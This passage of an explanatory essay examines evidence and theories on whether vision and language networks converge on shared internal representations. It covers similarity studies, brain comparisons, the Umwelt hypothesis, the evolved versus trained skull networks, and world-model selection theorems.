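The second experiment is flawed because its tasks became harder as they became more alike. Naming the shape alone involves eight categories, while naming all three attributes involves 800. By the contravariance principle, the added difficulty alone could make the networks more similar. A cleaner test would compare two pairs of networks. In the first pair, both networks would name shape and digit. In the second, one would name shape and digit and the other would name shape and colour. Each network would then have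 80 categories.

Li and colleagues also measured the mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) between each kind of overlap and CKA. It was 0.36 for data overlap, 0.57 for task overlap and 0.75 when both increased together. These figures do not show which kind of overlap affects CKA more, because the experiments used different pictures and mutual information doesn't measure how much CKA rises.

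*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, a broader survey, found little influence from any single factor. It reduced the activity of each of 162 vision networks to 50 dimensions, such as one that is high for pictures of animals or food, and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other networks. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match in every other network. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54.

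Among 64 networks trained on the same classification task, neither the type of architecture nor a larger set of training pictures made a significant difference. The task did matter among 23 networks with the same architecture and data. Those that classified objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those that did simpler tasks such as removing noise. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.1.

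"No significant difference" is weak evidence in comparisons this small, some of which involved about ten networks. The score also measures how typical a network is of the whole collection, so two architectures could have the same average score and still differ from each other. Still, if architecture caused most of the agreement, one would expect convolutional networks, the most common type, to stand out as the most typical, and they didn't.

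### Dimensions shared with the brain

Brains ought to be more independent cases, since they did not learn by gradient descent or from downloaded pictures. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared human brains with four sets of vision networks. The networks in the first set differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second in architecture, and those in the third in task. The networks in the fourth were untrained.

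The researchers broke each network's activity into separate dimensions, more than 200,000 in all. They measured a dimension's universality by how well the activity of the other networks predicted it, and its brain similarity by how well brain scans predicted it. The scans came from eight people who had looked at the same 872 pictures.

Most dimensions were specific to one network and had no clear match in the brain. A small minority scored high on both universality and brain similarity. In the trained sets, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.61 and 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 after Chen and Bonner controlled for the tendency of universal dimensions to account for more of a network's activity. Keeping only the ten, or even five, most universal dimensions of each network hardly changed its overall similarity to the brain. Untrained networks also shared dimensions,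 but these matched the brain much less closely and mostly reflected simple features such as brightness gradients.

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls this "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world is organised that way.

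Chen and Bonner are more cautious and point out that universality always depends on which networks are in the set. If every network had learned to count red pixels, for example, counting red pixels would be universal. Most of their networks had also learned from similar pictures. But in a preliminary check, networks trained on different kinds of pictures, including faces, objects and places, still strongly shared some dimensions.

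The main criticism comes from *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026), which argues that such comparisons sample only a small, human-centred group of systems. People took the training pictures and chose the categories, and architectures such as convolutional networks borrow features from the visual system. On this view, the brain is not an independent case, because humans designed the networks it is compared with.

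They also object that flexible methods of predicting one system's activity from another's can hide differences. Chen and Bonner had partly answered this by matching dimensions one to one, without fitted weights, and finding much the same pattern. The objection about sampling is harder to answer. In the survey of 162 networks, for instance, further training to match human judgments made eight of nine networks more typical of the collection. This could mean that people and networks have both captured the structure of the visual world, or equally that the collection was human-centred to begin with.

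### The world, the Umwelt or the training set

Anyone who attributes convergence to the world or the task has to explain why one representation would be better than the rest. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that networks are all modelling the same reality. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) bases its explanation on the space needed to store exceptions. A network can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, but every new setting without grass requires a correction. Suppose the grass rule takes 100 bits to store, a rule based on the cow's shape takes 500, and each new setting adds 50 bits of exceptions to the grass rule. After eight settings the two rules take the same space, and beyond that the shape rule takes less. Brains and networks that face enough variety with limited resources should therefore come to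 rely on features that stay reliable when conditions change.

Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge the rival explanation that shared images, tasks and architecture are enough. They propose testing the two explanations by holding the data and architecture fixed while varying the range of changing conditions that a network experiences in training. If they are right, a range closer to an animal's should make the network resemble that animal's brain more than accuracy alone would predict. This is a useful test, but changing the conditions also changes what the network sees, so a positive result would fit Bosch's view as well.

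*Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the colour red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to networks, whose Umwelt depends on their data, architecture and training goals. They hypothesise that the more systems overlap in their inputs, goals and resources, the more similar their representations are. A bat and a bee should agree about some things, such as where solid obstacles are, and differ about others without either being wrong.

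Bosch and colleagues' best evidence is that many differences between systems are systematic. Vision networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and people who learn to read develop a brain region for written words. Such differences would be hard to explain if there were one best representation and every departure from it were an error. But the Platonic hypothesis concerns what happens as systems become larger and more general, so a specialised animal like a bee is not a clear counterexample. Bosch and colleagues reply that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not see as humans do, which seems likely, though nobody has tested it.

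The Umwelt hypothesis could explain any match between two systems by some overlap and any mismatch by some difference. It is therefore testable only if researchers measure the overlap first and use it to predict how similar the systems will be.

A third group attributes most of the agreement to shared data and design. Usama and Chang, who found untrained language models more alike than trained ones, also split each trained model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models share a way of encoding questions but not a way of answering them. The lower figure is more reliable because chance can inflate CKA. But all their models were transformers, so the experiment can't show how much of the early agreement would remain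 with a different architecture.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

These explanations all concern why networks agree. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that do exactly the same job but have very different internal structures.

Each network draws a picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of random variants. The researchers gave a second network the same layers and new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same skull. The two pictures look identical.

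Because the input is a position, each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the units' pictures are disorderly, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, while changing one in the copy smears the picture.

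The copy might contain the same features in a rotated form that is hard to recognise. Kumar and colleagues checked this by looking for a better set of directions in its activity, and by changing many weights at once in random directions, but the difference remained. Their example is very simple, since the entire task is a single picture. The selection was also unusual, because visitors to Picbreeder kept choosing parents whose offspring varied in interesting ways. Even so, one such pair is enough to refute the claim that a task and architecture together always force one internal organisation. It also suggests that the optimiser matters, which most studies of convergence never vary.

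A smaller example shows how organisation can differ without affecting the output. The function y = |x| can be written in two ways:

y = k(max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0))

y = a max(x, 0) + b max(−x, 0)

If k, a and b are all 1, the outputs are the same for every x. But raising k makes both sides steeper, while raising a affects only one side.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that a network's internal organisation affects later learning. They repeatedly trained networks to change part of a picture or function and then restore it. Well-organised networks kept the rest largely intact, as long as the change suited their organisation, while conventionally trained networks damaged it much more. They also point out that there can be more than one good organisation. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to a repeating triangular wave, so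 a network could learn either rule from data in that range.

### Proofs that competent agents need a world model

A selection theorem is a proof that any system that performs well enough must have a certain property. It can support a claim of necessity without a count of cases.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved one for agents that pursue goals. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and every state is reachable from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made of up to n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem guarantees that its choices determine an estimate of each P with an error of at most

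√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose the probability P that an action leads to s′ is 0.3. A researcher tells the agent to try the action 100 times and to aim for one of two outcomes, either that s′ follows more than k times or that it follows at most k times. The agent's first move reveals which outcome it has chosen. As k increases, a competent agent will switch from the first outcome to the second when k is about 30, so the switching point divided by 100 estimates P.

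If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps and succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, the formula gives an error below 0.07 for this P. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives a different bound, which falls to 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.005, for a perfect agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) had earlier proved that agents that still perform well after their environment changes must have learned an approximate model of its causes and effects.

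The theorem has exceptions. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a world model, because its choices show only which action is better, not by how much. It would choose the same action whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Agents can also ignore rare events. If P is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of almost 0.005, so the agent might behave as if the event never happens.

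The larger gap is that the theorem doesn't determine what form the world model takes inside the agent. Richens and colleagues describe learning such a policy as "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model, meaning that one can calculate the model from the agent's choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, even though none of its entries is a probability. Similarly, any method that looks only at outputs would extract the same information from both skull networks. In Marr's terms, the theorem constrains the problem the agent has solved but not the procedure or mechanism it uses.

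Fixing the form requires further assumptions. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies transducers, systems with hidden states that receive actions and produce outputs. A machine with two states can produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A machine with four states can do the same, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the two-state machine. If all machines with the same behaviour reduced in this way to the same smallest machine, behaviour would fix at least the core of their structure.

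In general, shared behaviour does not guarantee shared structure. Some behaviours have several implementations with no common core, and Cifuentes proves that allowing approximate matches does not solve the problem. Stronger results hold for linear transducers, whose states are vectors that each step transforms linearly. If two linear transducers behave almost alike and neither has more dimensions than it needs, both map approximately onto the same minimal structure. A similar result holds, under mild conditions, if the last state, action and output always determine the next state. Whether real networks meet these conditions is an empirical question, and large networks usually have many more dimensions than they need.

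### The design of a decisive experiment

An experiment to decide between these explanations would start with a claim precise enough to be proved wrong, such as that any network able to classify a certain set of objects with 90% accuracy will group them in a particular way. The researchers would fix the measure of similarity, the baselines and the required accuracy before training any networks.

They would then vary the task, data, architecture and optimiser, separately and in combination. The range should be much wider than usual, and Bosch and colleagues suggest unfamiliar architectures and neglected senses such as smell and echolocation. Simulated worlds would be especially useful because their structure can be changed. For example, an object's behaviour might depend on its shape in one world and its colour in another, and the explanations predict different matches in such cases.

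| Explanation | Networks that should match |
|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Those from the same world, even with different tasks and designs |
| Optimum of the task | Those with the same task, even with different data and designs |
| Umwelt | Those whose inputs, goals and resources overlap, in proportion to an overlap measured beforehand |
| Shared data and design | Only those with data or design in common |

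Variety matters more than the number of runs. With three data sets and three architectures, a researcher could train hundreds of networks on a task, but at most three of them could all differ in both data and architecture. If the structure appeared in all three, that would rule out only failure rates above 63%. Ten networks, each with its own data set and architecture, would rule out rates above 26%. The optimiser would still be hard to vary, because few methods other than gradient descent can train a large network.

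Even a match across all ten would show only that networks tend to find the structure. To test whether they need it, the researchers could train new networks to do the task while avoiding it, by minimising

task error + λ × similarity to the shared structure

A larger λ strengthens the penalty for similarity. If accuracy stays high while the similarity falls to its baseline, the task does not require the structure. The similarity measure has to capture the structure the claim is about, or a trivial change to the network could reduce the penalty. For instance, tripling one unit's activity and dividing its outgoing weights by three lowers CKA but leaves the calculation the same.

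If accuracy always collapses, the structure may be necessary, or the search may have missed an alternative. Researchers could test the search on the skull, where the organised network from Picbreeder is a known alternative. They could penalise similarity to the disorderly copy and see how often training finds a similarly organised network.
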